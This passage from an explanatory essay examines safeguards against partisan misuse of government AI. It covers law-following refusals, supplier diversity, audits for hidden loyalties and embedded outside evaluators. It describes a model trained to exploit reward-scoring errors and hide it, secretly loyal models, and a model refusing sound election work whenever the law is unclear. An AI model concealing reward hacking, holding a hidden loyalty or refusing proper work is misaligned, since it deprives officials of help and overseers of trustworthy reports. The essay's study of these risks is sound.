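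Such a system would have caught several of the abuses in India. A model could have checked in a second whether the superintendent who had Haryana 24's page blocked was senior enough to do so. It could also have identified the legal flaw in the forged Delhi police notices on the first day.

Law-following AI would do much less to prevent biased enforcement that is legal. Russian courts refused to find the metro detentions unlawful, and India's takedown rules let officials act against a very wide range of content. An incumbent with a parliamentary majority can also change the law that the AI follows. And selective enforcement often consists of decisions that are individually correct. If officials ask a system to investigate 500 opposition donors, each of whom may have broken a rule, it would have to notice that nobody had asked about the government's donors to detect the bias.

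Developers can't yet make refusals completely reliable, and software lets people repeat a request. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99% of the time and treats each request afresh, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 requests is 63%. An official who asked a human colleague 100 times to falsify a voter roll would almost certainly be exposed in the press. Forethought therefore recommends that developers log requests and review them for patterns, as well as train models to refuse. In a government office, the reviewers should not work for the minister who made the requests.

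A model that refuses whenever the law is unclear would be of little use to an honest election official, because election law is often unclear. It might also refuse a proper order during a crisis. Firm refusal is best suited to acts that no reading of the law allows, such as falsifying a vote count, with doubtful cases going to a court or an independent official.

### Several suppliers and audits for hidden loyalties

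Forethought also advises governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. How much this helps depends on how the systems work together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each of three suppliers has built a secret loyalty into its system, independently of the others. If an electoral body strikes off a voter only when all three systems agree, the relevant risk is that all three are compromised, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If it instead gives each system a third of the country, the relevant risk is that at least one is compromised, which has a 27% chance, although each compromised system can harm only its own third.

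The suppliers may not be independent, for instance if they train their models on similar data or one company's models help to build another's. Using several suppliers also doesn't prevent singular loyalty that comes from the buyer. If a minister gives the same partisan instruction to three honest systems, they may all follow it.

Audits can look for secret loyalties directly. To test the idea, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

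The test was small, with only four teams and one model, and the model's hidden aim was not loyalty to a person. The auditors were also at least as capable as the model, whereas Forethought worries about a leading company having much stronger AI than anyone who might check its work. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can only chat with a model may miss what an auditor with full access would find. Forethought says auditors should ideally see the training code and a history of who changed it, as well as the model and its data.

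### Bans on partisan use, and who enforces them

Forethought's rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests is the safeguard most directly relevant to elections. Many democracies already apply a similar rule to civil servants. Forethought's rule would clearly forbid an incumbent from using a ministry's AI to write campaign messages or pick opposition donors to investigate. A system that scans for false claims about polling day is harder to classify, because one party may make more such claims than another. Forethought suggests giving oversight to several groups, so that the ruling party would not be the only judge.

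Without that condition, the rule could become a tool for the side in power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of a harmful ideology was diversity, equity and inclusion, which mostly his opponents support, though few people would object to the standards themselves. The order may lead to fairer models, since tests have found that some lean against the right. It also shows how an office holder can help define bias in systems that might later enforce rules against rivals.

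Other safeguards have the same weakness. A government worried about AI-enabled coups might decide to put its own trusted people in charge of the leading developers, or to merge those developers into one national project. Either party could do this believing that it was preventing the other from seizing power. Even an audit for secret loyalties would be dangerous if the auditor answered to one party, because they could overlook a loyalty that helped that party or invent one as an excuse to take over a company.

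Forethought argues that because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have reason to agree now that nobody should. That reason holds while power is likely to change hands, but it weakens when one party is confident of winning, which is when a safeguard is most needed. India's panel for choosing election commissioners illustrates the practical problem, because the government can always outvote the opposition on it. An oversight body for government AI should at least not let one side appoint a majority of its members.

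Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but still thinks they would help because many people seize power only when an easy opportunity comes along. This seems especially plausible for gradual erosion, since a minister who would never design a partisan system might well misuse one that already existed.

### Developers who judge their own compliance

AI developers write many of the rules that would prevent these abuses, train the models to follow them, and judge whether the training worked. This gives them a conflict of interest, although, like Meta's engineers, they also know their systems best. A compromise is to let outsiders work inside the company and publicly report their findings.

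In autumn 2026 two leading developers began to try this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with outside evaluators.

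The terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details from Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
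| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, using what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | A public report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
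| What the assessor can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and missing confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have access like employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, but an employee who wants to report wrongdoing may not want the company to know about the conversation.

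OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed to plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings.

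Anthropic's stated terms are better, but its redactions still limit what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this evidence was missing. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as an Indian account holder has to trust a judge who reads a secret blocking order.

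An outsider can publicly disagree with a developer, even with redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that checks its own thresholds in private can settle such a close call in its own favour, perhaps without noticing.

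Evaluators have an interest in not offending AI companies that provide them with money, future contracts or access to models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR is funded by donations but receives access to models from the companies it assesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

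Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding from several developers would reduce each one's influence. Government funding would make the evaluator depend on an incumbent instead of a company, unless the money came with the kind of protection a good electoral commission has.

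None of the announced OpenAI assessments is mainly about elections or about whose orders a model would follow. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive might pass that test, because it would be doing what one of the company's leaders intended. Forethought expects secret loyalties to start in systems a company uses internally, and Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing anything about such systems.
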